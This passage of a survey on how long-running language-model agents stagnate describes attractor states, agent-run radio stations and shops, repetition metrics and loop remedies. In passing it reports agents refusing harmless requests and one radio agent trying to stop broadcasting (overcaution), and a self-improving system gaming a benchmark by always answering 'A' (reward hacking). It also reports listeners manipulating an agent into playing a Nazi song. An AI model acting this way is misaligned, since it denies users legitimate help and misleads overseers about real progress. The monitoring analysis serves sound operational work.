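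To measure how separate these regions are, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between one model's end points and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of the first model's own end points. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model passes, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But this score can't fall below 1. If W is a model's spread, the average squared distance between the end points of models A and B is

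d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between their centers)².

Dividing by W(A) always gives at least 1, and two models with identical end points would score 2. Half of the models score below 2. The repeat runs are better evidence. Selected debates ended in similar regions when started from three random seeds, and the models still separated from one another when neither agent had a side to defend.

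The models' behavior also depended on their partner. Claude Haiku strongly influenced the models it debated, and they picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. One model's habits may therefore spread through a group of agents, so adding a second model does not guarantee a different point of view.

The best-known attractor is a drift toward gratitude and mysticism that Anthropic reported in 2025 and named "spiritual bliss". Ko and Geiping cite a rate above 90% in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested whether other models do the same. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt, with five conversations for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3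 235B shifted to spiritual or purely symbolic language within the first half and kept using it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

The result extends the finding to three more developers and shows that the state is far from universal. One weakness of the method is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a tested model and the judge that sorted the conversations into phases. The phases also came from earlier descriptions of spiritual bliss, so the sorting could not show what other end state a model had reached. On the researchers' maps of the message vectors, the three other models also ended in fairly consistent regions.

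The end state of an idle conversation can affect how a long-running agent handles its next job if the conversation stays in memory. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations in the models' context and then asked them unrelated questions. The models described the world as safer and more alive than before, and they gave more safe answers to dangerous requests wherever there was room to improve. Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests. Even a conversation about arithmetic made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to misuse, so spiritual language may not be the cause.

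A lone agent without a task does not necessarily fall into mystical talk. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave single agents a persistent memory and let them run without instructions, in 18 runs with six models. Some agents organized projects and worked on them over many turns. Others investigated their own thinking or built theories about their own nature. What an agent did depended heavily on the model, and some models took the same course in every run. An operator who sees only one run may therefore mistake a predictable model for an inventive one.

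### Radio stations that ran for months

The radio station test gave agents a goal, tools and contact with the world. Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) presents the stations as a media counterpart to the shops and vending machines the company had already handed over to AI. Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each ran one station, and The Decoder reports that they started with identical prompts and budgets of $20. According to Shimabukuro (2026), the agents were told to develop a radio personality, turn a profit and act as if the broadcast would never end. They could buy songs, search the news, plan a schedule, post on social media and check their audience figures.

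The AI agents running Andon Labs' broadcast stations had almost no audience for months, and Shimabukuro reports that they often drifted into repetitive patterns. Gemini developed strange recurring themes. Claude became preoccupied with ethics and politics and at one point tried to stop broadcasting. Grok kept falling into low-quality loops and later deteriorated so far that Andon Labs paused its station.

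In May 2026 Andon Labs publicized the stations, and thousands of listeners arrived. The company also gave the stations telephone access. Andon Labs described the following weeks in a July update, *Andon FM, Six Weeks Later*, which Shimabukuro summarizes in an article written with ChatGPT's help. The four stations had earned about $5,700 between them:

| Station's model | Hours of listening since launch | Revenue |
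|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 |

Claude often responded to particular listeners, and its station became the most popular. But the agents interpreted their job narrowly. They mostly bought songs, talked and reacted to whatever came in, although they could also have written software, bought advertising or emailed possible sponsors. They tended to spend their income on more songs rather than on finding an audience. An agent can therefore have plenty to say on air even after its business stops growing.

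New input could also cause new repetition. After a listener paid Grok one dollar, Grok treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Other listeners talked Gemini into switching languages and, once, into playing a Nazi marching song. An audience gives an agent something to respond to, but listeners may want something quite different from what the operator wants.

The stations are a poor basis for comparing models because each model had only one, which makes it impossible to separate chance from the model's own tendencies. Andon Labs also replaced models with newer versions partway through. One new model inherited a history that was already repetitive, and its repetition may have come from that text rather than from its own tendencies. The harness was simple, and a better one might have prevented some of the loops. The revenue figures measure popularity, so they don't show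 whether listeners made the stations less repetitive.

### An office shop that improved

A shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office had a better outcome. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up an agent called Claudius to choose the stock, set prices and deal with customers by chat. In its first months in 2025 it lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. In *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared after it gave Claudius newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and procedures such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

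This is the operator's account of its own product. People changed the model, the tools and the rules between the bad weeks and the good ones, so the improvement does not show that Claudius learned by itself. It does show that an agent can run a business for months without its results getting steadily worse. The shop also had customers who placed orders and complained, which the radio stations lacked for a long time.

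Anthropic added a second agent to the same shop as chief executive, to keep Claudius disciplined. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night in dreamy conversation about eternal transcendence. This closely resembles the spiritual end state from the laboratory conversations, even though these agents had a commercial purpose and did useful work during the day.

### New results and recycled ideas in research

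Research offers the strongest counterexample to the idea that language models can only recombine what is already in a conversation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

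Claude worked on the proof with human guidance, not in a closed loop. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A formal proof also faces an unusually strict test, because a wrong step fails however convincing it sounds. The finished proof doesn't show how often the search went in circles, but it does refute any general claim that long work with a language model must end in old ideas.

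Most research has no such test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

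Epoch AI observed models reusing ideas within a single task, but it did not follow one agent for months to see whether it stagnated. Such reuse would make stagnation more likely if an agent built its later attempts on its first ones. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, and an agent with that preference would judge poorly which of its results to keep in memory.

### Goals, feedback and fresh input

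The cases differ in what the agents were trying to do, what told them whether they were succeeding and what new material reached them.

| Case | Goal | Outside feedback | Fresh input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-agent conversations (Kong and colleagues) | None in the main runs | None | None in the main runs | Fewer topics, then a plateau |
| Debates (Ko and Geiping) | Argue one side | None | None after the opening | A style typical of the model within 20 turns |
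| Radio before the launch | Profit and a personality | Almost none | News and songs | Repetitive patterns |
| Radio after the launch | The same | Listeners and payments | Calls and messages too | Some income, but a simple routine |
| Office shop | Profit | Sales and complaints | Orders and requests | Fewer losses after people improved it |
| Epoch AI's research tasks | A finished piece of work | Grades afterward | Task materials | Reused ideas and first attempts |
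| Riemann hypothesis | A proof | A mathematician and a proof checker | A mathematician's guidance | A new result |

The radio agents had a goal and access to each day's news during their repetitive months, so a goal and new material were not enough to prevent repetition. The agents faced little consequence for being dull. In both the shop and the proof, something outside the agent could reject bad work. Coding agents that spend weeks on one program can get similar help from failing tests.

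This pattern is only suggestive, because the successful cases also involved people who changed or steered the system, and they used different models and harnesses. The human involvement may explain their success. A proper test would run the same agent several times, removing the goal, the feedback or the fresh input one at a time.

The office shop comes closest to such a comparison. The same two agents with the same instructions did useful work when customers were around and drifted when they had only each other to talk to. Even before anyone runs the proper experiment, an operator can let agents stop when they have no work and keep their idle conversation out of long-term memory.

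## Measuring repetition and lost variety

A short script that reads an agent's log can detect some kinds of stagnation. To detect others, the operator has to compare the meanings of the agent's outputs or regularly give it a set of test tasks. Operators can reasonably start with the simple log-based measures, as long as they know which kinds of stagnation these miss.

### Exact repeats

The cheapest measure looks for steps that told the agent nothing new. Chen and colleagues give each step a signature that combines the action with the observation that came back:

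x(t) = (κ(a(t)), o(t))

Here a(t) is the tool call at step t, o(t) is the observation, and κ puts the call into a standard form so that formatting differences don't count. A step is a repeat if its signature has already appeared in the run. This invented trace shows a coding agent fixing a bug:

| Step | Action | Observation | Repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests | 2 failures | No |
| 2 | Read file A | Text of A | No |
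| 3 | Read file B | Text of B | No |
| 4 | Read file A | Text of A | Yes |
| 5 | Edit file A | Saved | No |
| 6 | Run tests | 1 failure | No |
| 7 | Read file B | Text of B | Yes |
| 8 | Run tests | 1 failure | Yes |
| 9 | Edit file B | Saved | No |
| 10 | Run tests | 0 failures | No |

Three of the ten steps are repeats, so the share of looping steps is 30%. Counting repeated actions alone would give 50%, because it would include the test runs at steps 6 and 10, which returned new results. Chen and colleagues' "loop rate" is the share of runs with at least one repeat. This run would count toward it even though the agent fixed the bug.

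Polling a slow job can raise a false alarm, as the inbox checks described earlier would, because the agent keeps getting the answer "still running" even when it is right to wait. *Loop Detection*, a documentation page for the PraisonAI agent framework, lists separate detectors for ordinary repeats, polling without progress and alternation between two calls. An operator can also give polling its own limit, based on how long the job normally takes. A detector can also miss a real loop if every answer contains a timestamp, because no two observations match. Observations therefore need a standard form as well.

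An agent may also retrace its steps for a good reason, such as backing out of a dead end. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents, therefore tracks the state of the environment and counts a loop only when the agent returns to an earlier state and then immediately repeats the same circuit. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, 32% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's actions were in such loops, compared with 0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. But the absence of loops is weak evidence of progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored 0% for loops in an online shopping test, where it completed only 41% of the tasks.

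Checks for exact repeats also miss an agent that keeps adjusting one idea. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 rounds each to improve a program that trains a language model. Between 84% and 96% of the proposals were new in the sense that no earlier proposal had set the same variables to the same values. But only between 22% and 48% changed a combination of variables that the model had not changed before.

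GPT-5.5 scored 96% on the strict count and 22% on the looser one. In 64 rounds it changed the same variables as in the round before, which is a form of narrowing. In 60 rounds, DeepSeek V4 Pro instead returned to a combination it had tried and abandoned, which is closer to a cycle. Models that tried more new combinations tended to improve the program more (correlation 0.79), but with only six models this could be chance (p = 0.063). Most models also tried more new combinations early on, when improvements are probably easiest to find.

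### Action entropy

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its actions over its tools. For a window of recent steps, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of steps that used tool i.

Suppose that in ten steps an agent searches four times, reads three times, edits twice and tests once. Its entropy is 1.85 bits. A week later, ten steps contain nine searches and one read, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy makes these numbers easier to interpret: the agent went from using the equivalent of 3.6 tools equally often to using 1.4. (These counts are illustrative.)

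Calculating the entropy of an agent's tool calls takes little compute because it needs only the tools' names, but it ignores the order and arguments of the calls. An agent that searches, reads, edits and tests in the same order forever scores 2 bits, the maximum for four tools. Many agents do nearly everything through one tool that runs code, so their entropy stays near zero however varied their work is. Sorting these agents' commands into types, such as reading and editing, makes the measure more useful.

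*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) points out that low tool entropy may reflect appropriate specialization, and that high entropy may come from either broad exploration or an inability to choose the right tool. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used high entropy to detect "meltdown", the point where an agent stops working coherently. They raised an alarm when entropy over a five-step window was above a threshold and had also jumped since the previous window. They tuned the threshold and the minimum jump on human-labeled runs. Their description of meltdown includes looping over the same tool calls, but five calls to one tool have zero entropy, so this alarm would miss the simplest loop. An operator who wants to catch both incoherent behavior and simple loops needs an upper and a lower entropy limit.

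An operator who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to wait for a window to fill. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) calculates the entropy of an agent's next choice among 17 actions directly from those probabilities. It considers this entropy alongside the most likely action, because an agent can be confident in a wrong choice.

### Variety of meaning

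Measuring meaning requires embeddings, the text vectors described earlier. Besides the distance from the start, Kong and colleagues measure the distance between adjacent windows:

1 − cos(e(t), e(t−1)), where e(t) is the vector for window t.

If both distances level off and the adjacent distance is small, the agent has settled in one place. If the adjacent distance stays large, the agent is still moving, but it may be returning to places it has already been. Suppose an agent writes about shipping in odd weeks and insurance in even weeks, and the two topics have a cosine similarity of 0. The adjacent distance is 1 every week, which looks like constant exploration. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each time step as one minus its greatest similarity to any earlier step, which would detect this repetition. The agent's score is 0 from the third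 week on. The paper applies the score to images of simulated worlds, but the formula works for any embedding.

Distances between windows don't show how varied the material within a window is. For that, Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that estimates how many distinct items a collection effectively contains. It starts with a table K of the similarity between every pair of n items, where identical items score 1. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as shares in an entropy calculation:

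Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Take two identical reports and one unrelated report. The similarity table is

K = [1 1 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 1],

and the eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is (2/3)(0.405) + (1/3)(1.099) = 0.637, and exp(0.637) is about 1.9. The three reports therefore amount to 1.9 effective items. The score falls slightly short of 2 because the two distinct contents are not equally common. Three identical reports would score 1, and three unrelated reports would score 3.

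Computing the score takes little time for the few hundred texts in a typical window. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the time for the general calculation grows with the cube of the number of items, so twice as many texts can take eight times as long. Windows should contain similar amounts of text, because a larger sample has more room for variety. Friedman and Dieng also advise using a quality measure alongside the score, since unrelated nonsense would score very well. The score cannot detect a return to earlier topics, because an agent that covers the same five topics every week gets the same score each time.

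Vocabulary is easier to measure than meaning, but measuring it can miss a loss of variety in what an agent says. An agent might report "Sales rose slightly in Leeds" on Monday, "Revenue edged upward across Porto" on Tuesday and "Takings climbed modestly around Osaka" on Wednesday. Its vocabulary grows from 5 words to 10 to 15, and an exact check finds no repeats, yet every report describes a small increase in sales somewhere. A running total of distinct words can never fall, so an increase is weak evidence of variety. Kong and colleagues saw the same pattern in the long conversations they ran.

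Embeddings have the opposite weakness. They may place these reports close together even if the difference between Leeds and Osaka is what the operator needs to know. A person should read some of the texts that score as similar before anyone treats the score as evidence of stagnation.

### Activity and progress

An agent can avoid repeats and keep its variety without getting closer to its goal. Measures of progress include lasting changes in the state of the agent's work, the number of tasks closed, and the score on held-out tasks, which the agent never practices on. These tend to take more work than measures of repetition or variety because someone has to define what counts as done.

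The number of closed tasks is a poor measure of progress when each task takes days, since it may stay at zero through a productive week. Khanal and colleagues give partial credit for unfinished tasks. For one database bug, an agent earned 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduced the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. Across ten models, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. In document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so an operator needs a separate baseline for each kind of work.

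Measures computed for one agent at a time can miss a failure between agents. For example, one agent might add detail to a shared help page whenever a customer finds it unclear, while another shortens the page whenever it exceeds a length limit. Each edit returns a new version number, so neither agent's signature repeats. Both agents close a ticket every day, but versions 1, 3, 5 and 7 of the page are identical. To catch this, the operator can store a fingerprint of the page's text after each edit, without the version number, and compare it with all earlier fingerprints. Counting a ticket as closed only if it stays closed for a week would also help.

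tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (2026), a blog post, describes a similar case in which two bots kept passing a request to each other. One bot's count of transferred requests and the other's count of received tasks rose together, so both dashboards looked healthy. The operator needs to follow the request as well as the bots.

### When should a self-improving system stop?

In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) turn a progress measure into a stopping rule. They studied systems that rewrite their own prompts or skill documents (stored instructions for a type of task). In each round, the system proposes a new version, tests it against the current one on the same validation tasks, and keeps the new version if it solves more.

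Yin and colleagues decide when to stop by using the results of every proposal, including the rejected ones. Validation accuracy stays flat whenever the system rejects a proposal, so a flat curve is weak evidence that the proposals are no longer promising. For each task, X is 1 if the new version fixes a failure, −1 if it breaks something that worked, and 0 if the result is the same. The operator chooses ε, the smallest average gain that makes another round worthwhile. Yin and colleagues set ε at 0.01, or one percentage point.

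The test works like a bet that worthwhile gains have ended. It starts with a stake of 1 and, for every task, multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − X), where λ controls the size of the bet.

With λ fixed at 0.4, an unchanged result multiplies the stake by 1.004, a broken task by 1.404 and a fixed task by 0.604. On 200 tasks, a round in which nothing changes multiplies the stake by about 2.2, and four such rounds bring it to about 24. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 20 with δ set to 0.05. A new bet also starts in every round so that early improvements don't delay the alarm, and the rule uses the largest stake. The system estimates that useful improvement ended in the round when that bet started, and returns the version from just before that round.

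Yin and colleagues tested this on a system called SkillOpt with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, using a version of the rule that adjusts λ as results come in.

| Benchmark | Stopped at | Tokens saved | Test accuracy when stopped early | Test accuracy after full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Round 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | Round 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | Round 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

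None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for OfficeQA runs from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 6.4, which does not rule out a substantial loss. No alarm went off on SpreadsheetBench, where validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds. Using 100 validation tasks instead of 200 delayed the alarm from round 4 to round 6 on SearchQA and to round 5 on GSM8K.

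In a run on the benchmark LiveMath, the alarm went off in round 8. Without it, the system would have adopted a skill in round 16 that made the model answer "A" without reasoning, which exploited an uneven distribution of correct answers. The rule does not detect cheating, though. If the system had found this trick in round 3, the jump in validation accuracy would have looked like real progress. The operator therefore also needs held-out tasks that are not used to choose versions.

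A δ of 0.05 guarantees only that, if worthwhile gains continued indefinitely, the average time to a false alarm would be at least 20 rounds, half the budget of the 40-round runs. It does not limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to 5%. An agent that improves itself once a day could have a false alarm about every three weeks. The rule also assumes a fixed set of tasks, so in a long-running agent an alarm may be a reason to supply new tasks rather than end the run.

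### Change without novelty

Measures from artificial life can be used to find cycles in what an agent keeps. *The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, extends evolutionary activity statistics with measures of change, novelty, complexity and ecology. To filter out short-lived variants, it keeps only components, such as genomes, that still have descendants after a set number of generations. Change counts the surviving components that were absent at the previous check, while novelty counts those that have never passed the filter before. Complexity is the largest number of parts in any single component that would cause harm if removed, and ecology is the entropy of the mix of components.

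High change with no novelty is a sign of cycling. Dolson and colleagues evolved strings of 0s and 1s and penalized strings for resembling each other. The population kept changing more than the baseline, but by the end it produced no more novelty, presumably because it was returning to old strings.

For an AI agent, the components could be its saved skills, and the filter could keep only skills that the agent still uses a month later. If it relies on skills A and B in March, C and D in April, and A and B again in May, then May has a change of 2 and a novelty of 0. Dolson and colleagues tested their measures only on these strings and on Avida, so applying them to AI agents is an extrapolation. Counting change and novelty requires only a log of the skills the agent used. Complexity would be much harder to measure, because someone would have to remove each part of a skill and test the result.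 It also can't be inferred from the other measures. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity, and adaptation were only loosely connected in a digital organism.

### A monitoring plan

A threshold is of little use without a baseline from healthy runs. The operator should choose periods in which the agent did useful work, have someone read samples to confirm this, and record the normal range of every measure in those periods. Each type of work needs its own range, since an agent that writes reports will use fewer tools than one that fixes software.

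Several independent runs help separate the agent's habits from chance. Khanal and colleagues repeated each task three times. Kong and colleagues found that six runs per model gave more certain estimates of the difference between runs than three did. An operator with only one live agent can start several copies from the same saved state and give them the same tasks in a test environment.

The windows have to match the type of stagnation. A short window finds a loop before it wastes much money, but a three-week cycle is invisible in any single week. This plan for a coding agent that takes 2,000 steps a day is illustrative:

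| Measure | Window | Raise an alarm when |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repeated steps | 100 steps | It is higher than in 99% of healthy windows |
| Action entropy | 100 steps | It is outside the middle 99% of healthy windows |
| Vendi Score and similarity to earlier weeks | 1 week | Either is worse than in 95% of healthy weeks, twice in a row |
| Tasks that stay closed | 1 week | The count is lower than in 95% of healthy weeks, twice in a row |
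| Held-out score | 2 weeks | It has not improved in three tests |

The agent produces 20 windows of 100 steps a day, so a threshold that 1% of healthy windows cross will cause a false alarm about every five days for each of the first two measures. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, catching a loop the same day is worth that time. Requiring two bad windows in a row would reduce false alarms to one in 500 days if the windows were independent, but an unusual task can last for several windows, so false alarms will be more frequent. The weekly thresholds are even less precise because five healthy runs of eight weeks give only 40 weekly windows, and the worst 5% of those is two weeks.

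An alarm's sensitivity should also depend on the response it triggers. A false alarm that sends a message wastes a few minutes, while one that stops the agent may lose a day's work. PraisonAI's detectors have two levels for this or a similar reason, first warning the agent and then blocking the call. Before relying on these alarms, the operator should insert a known loop and a known cycle into old logs and check that each sets off the right alarm.

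## Breaking repeated-action loops in language-model agents

Once an alarm flags a loop, the operator can cap its cost, block the repeated call, change how the model picks its actions, retrain the model or restructure the run. Which of these helps depends on why the model repeats itself.

### Why a model chooses the same action again

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied open models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They gave the models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, the larger model whose output it had learned from,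 looped in 4%. A student that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. The small model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

To find out how such errors produce loops, they trained small networks on a path-finding task. A start node leads to a root, where five paths branch off, and only one ends at the goal. The training examples are walks that step toward the goal 70% of the time and jump back to the start 30%. Jumping back is easy to learn because the input names the start node, but choosing the right branch is hard because the network has to trace each path to its end.

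A network that cannot tell the five branches apart spreads the 70% evenly over them, so each branch gets 14%. Jumping back keeps its 30% and is now the most likely single action, even though the training walks went forward more than twice as often. If p is the probability of the easy action and n is the number of branches, the easy action wins whenever

p > (1 − p)/n.

With p at 0.3, three branches are enough to make the network repeatedly walk from the start to the root and back under greedy choice. In the experiment, it reached the goal in 5.5% of greedy runs, while picking a branch at random would have reached it in 20%. After Pipis and colleagues shortened the paths, the network learned to choose the right branch and the loops nearly disappeared.

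Loops can also arise without a hard step. In a second version, the training walks picked a branch at random, returned to the start after a dead end and tried again. A perfect learner would give each branch a 20% probability on every visit to the start. The trained network's probabilities were only slightly off, but the branch it rated most likely stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy choice turned this slight preference into repeated trips down the same dead end, and the network reached the goal only 44% of the time. The second most likely branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy choice never takes that branch, so the network wasn't merely copying its last move. When the training walks slightly favored branches not yet visited, the repeats vanished and accuracy rose to 100%.

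A loop also gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. When Pipis and colleagues made one in every thousand training examples a pure loop, the probability of jumping back climbed toward 1 as a loop went on. This is a reason to act early, and there may be time to do so. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that work through a command line. They calculated action entropy from the model's token probabilities and found that it drifted away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

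The path-finding task is far simpler than an agent's real work, and the mathematics loops were repeated text rather than repeated tool calls. However, one check on a real model supports the first mechanism. Pipis and colleagues had the teacher continue a solution from the point where OpenThinker3-1.5B had fallen into a loop, using greedy decoding. The teacher made progress and did not loop.

### What temperature does to a preference

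At sampling temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so a lower temperature strengthens whatever preference the model already has. Suppose a model gives 60% to repeating a search and 40% to the useful next step:

| Temperature | Repeat | Useful step | Chance of ten repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 2.5% |
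| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Halving the temperature, for example, squares 0.6 and 0.4 to give 0.36 and 0.16, and 0.36 is 69% of their sum. The last column assumes that the preference stays fixed, which understates the danger if each repetition makes the next more likely.

With only these two options, no temperature can raise the probability of the useful step above 50%, so the agent needs at least two tries on average. A model that had learned the task would usually take the useful step at once. Pipis and colleagues measured this delay in a version of the path-finding task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches. At temperature 1, the network took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In the version with recurring small errors, the network and the perfect learner took almost the same number of steps. Temperature is therefore a reasonable fix for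 a slight bias, but it works poorly when the model has not learned the step.

### Limits on steps and spending

The simplest remedy is a hard limit, which doesn't fix the cause of a loop but restricts how much the loop can waste. *When Agents Do Not Stop* shows how developers come to omit such limits. It presents a program that reads an agent's source code, finds the paths by which the agent can return to an earlier point, and checks whether a firm limit covers each path. The program reported 74 possible failures in 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the projects, but the program looks only for missing limits that are visible in the code, so it doesn't count agents that make no progress within their limits.

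Retries accounted for 17 of the failures, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations between agents for 14. In one project, a planner keeps calling the model until it returns a plan the software can read, and silently discards every error. When the model returns an empty answer, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for a real answer to the history and calls the model again, so each failure makes the next call longer and more expensive.

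In many of these loops, the model controlled the exit. A loop that ends only when the model stops calling tools has no firm limit, because the model may never stop. Capping a coding agent at 25 turns doesn't limit the total number of turns if a reviewing agent can keep sending the work back. Nested limits also multiply, so 25 turns per review, 10 reviews and 3 attempts per call allow 750 model calls. Since a heartbeat keeps starting new turns in a long-running agent, the harness should track spending per task and per day, and store the count outside the model's context so that a new turn or a summary cannot reset it.

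Stopping an agent too readily can lower its success rate. Chen and colleagues, who trained looping agents on their own recoveries, compared many remedies on the same 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into puzzles an agent solves through tool calls. Their main agent, Qwen3-8B, used greedy decoding, had at most 30 rounds per task and summarized its history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. Without any remedy, it looped in 57.3% of tasks and solved 25.1%. Ending the run as soon as a detector flagged the agent as stuck reduced token use by about a tenth, but also reduced the share of tasks solved to 21.7%.

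### Blocking the repeated call

A duplicate blocker blocks a call that the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. Few repeated calls reach the outside world, which is important if the call sends an email or places an order. But in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 70% without it. The number of tasks solved barely changed, and the agent used slightly more tokens because the model still had to write out every blocked call.

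A blocker can also do harm. 30% of the unmodified agent's repeated calls returned something new, usually because the agent had changed something in between. A blocker that compares only the calls would return outdated information for these calls. The harness can avoid this by allowing a repeat after any action that could have changed the result, and by exempting calls that check for outside events.

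Agents that operate a screen need looser matching, since two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same pixel. *CANDID* (2026) checks each proposed action against a window of recent ones. Its rules flag clicks of the same type near an earlier target, repeated scrolling or waiting, and retyping the same text. They also flag any repeating pattern of two to four actions, such as alternating between two menus. Repeated scrolling is normal in a long document, so the thresholds need testing on runs where the agent is not stuck.

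### Reminders and separate monitors

Telling an agent that it is stuck may not stop it from proposing the same call again. Chen and colleagues tried a reminder and a version in which the model first criticized its own work. The share of tasks with a loop remained at 58.7% with the reminder and 55.3% with self-criticism, and neither version solved more tasks.

A separate monitor may judge an agent's progress better than the agent itself. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) had a second copy of a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, read the agent's three latest steps after every two steps. The monitor labeled the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck, and added advice to the agent's context when needed. In two early sessions on the liar paradox, the overlap in wording between consecutive steps fell by 52% and 62%, while running time rose by about 11%.

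In the wider test of six reasoning tasks, however, with three runs per condition, the monitor's average effect on quality was close to zero, and the agent did best without any monitor on three of the tasks. Khan and Khan suggest using monitors on tasks prone to loops, but the monitor helped on one of their two such tasks and hurt on the other. The quality scores came from the agent's own model. In several runs, the monitor never intervened, yet the scores matched or beat those of the unmonitored agent, so some of the gains were probably due to chance.

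Khan and Khan also trained a simple classifier to recognize trouble from the model's internal activity, which added no measurable running time. It did better on average, but its best version was trained on only 35 examples, which the first monitor had labeled. An operator can use the design without relying on the reported results, but should compare runs with and without the monitor on the agent's real tasks.

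### Adding randomness to actions or observations

When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature of tool-using agents from 0 to 0.7, the share of tasks with a loop rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, but the share solved also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%. A penalty on repeated tokens had much the same effect. Randomness may have produced more short loops, which count toward the loop rate, but fewer loops that made the agent fail the task. The gain in tasks solved could also be due to chance, since one run over 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

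Duan and colleagues raised the temperature adaptively. They compared the entropy of recent actions with that of runs that never looped, using a statistical test of whether one set of values tends to rank below the other. As an alternative, they replaced the agent's history with a summary.

| Model | Loop rate, no change | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
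| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Changing the temperature reduced loops more than summarizing did, but summarizing better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Summarizing helped even though routine compression makes loops more common. This may be because a summary made when a loop is near removes similar actions that would lead the model to repeat them, while routine compression also removes the record of useful work.

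Noise in what an agent observes can have a similar effect. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, used a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts, some of which blocked others. The agent had to discover the right order within 20 moves. In a simulation with GPT-4o, they sometimes reported the opposite of what a move had done. With accurate reports, the agent solved 23% of the puzzles. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved about two-thirds, and repeated sequences of moves were about 26% less common. Performance fell again with more noise.

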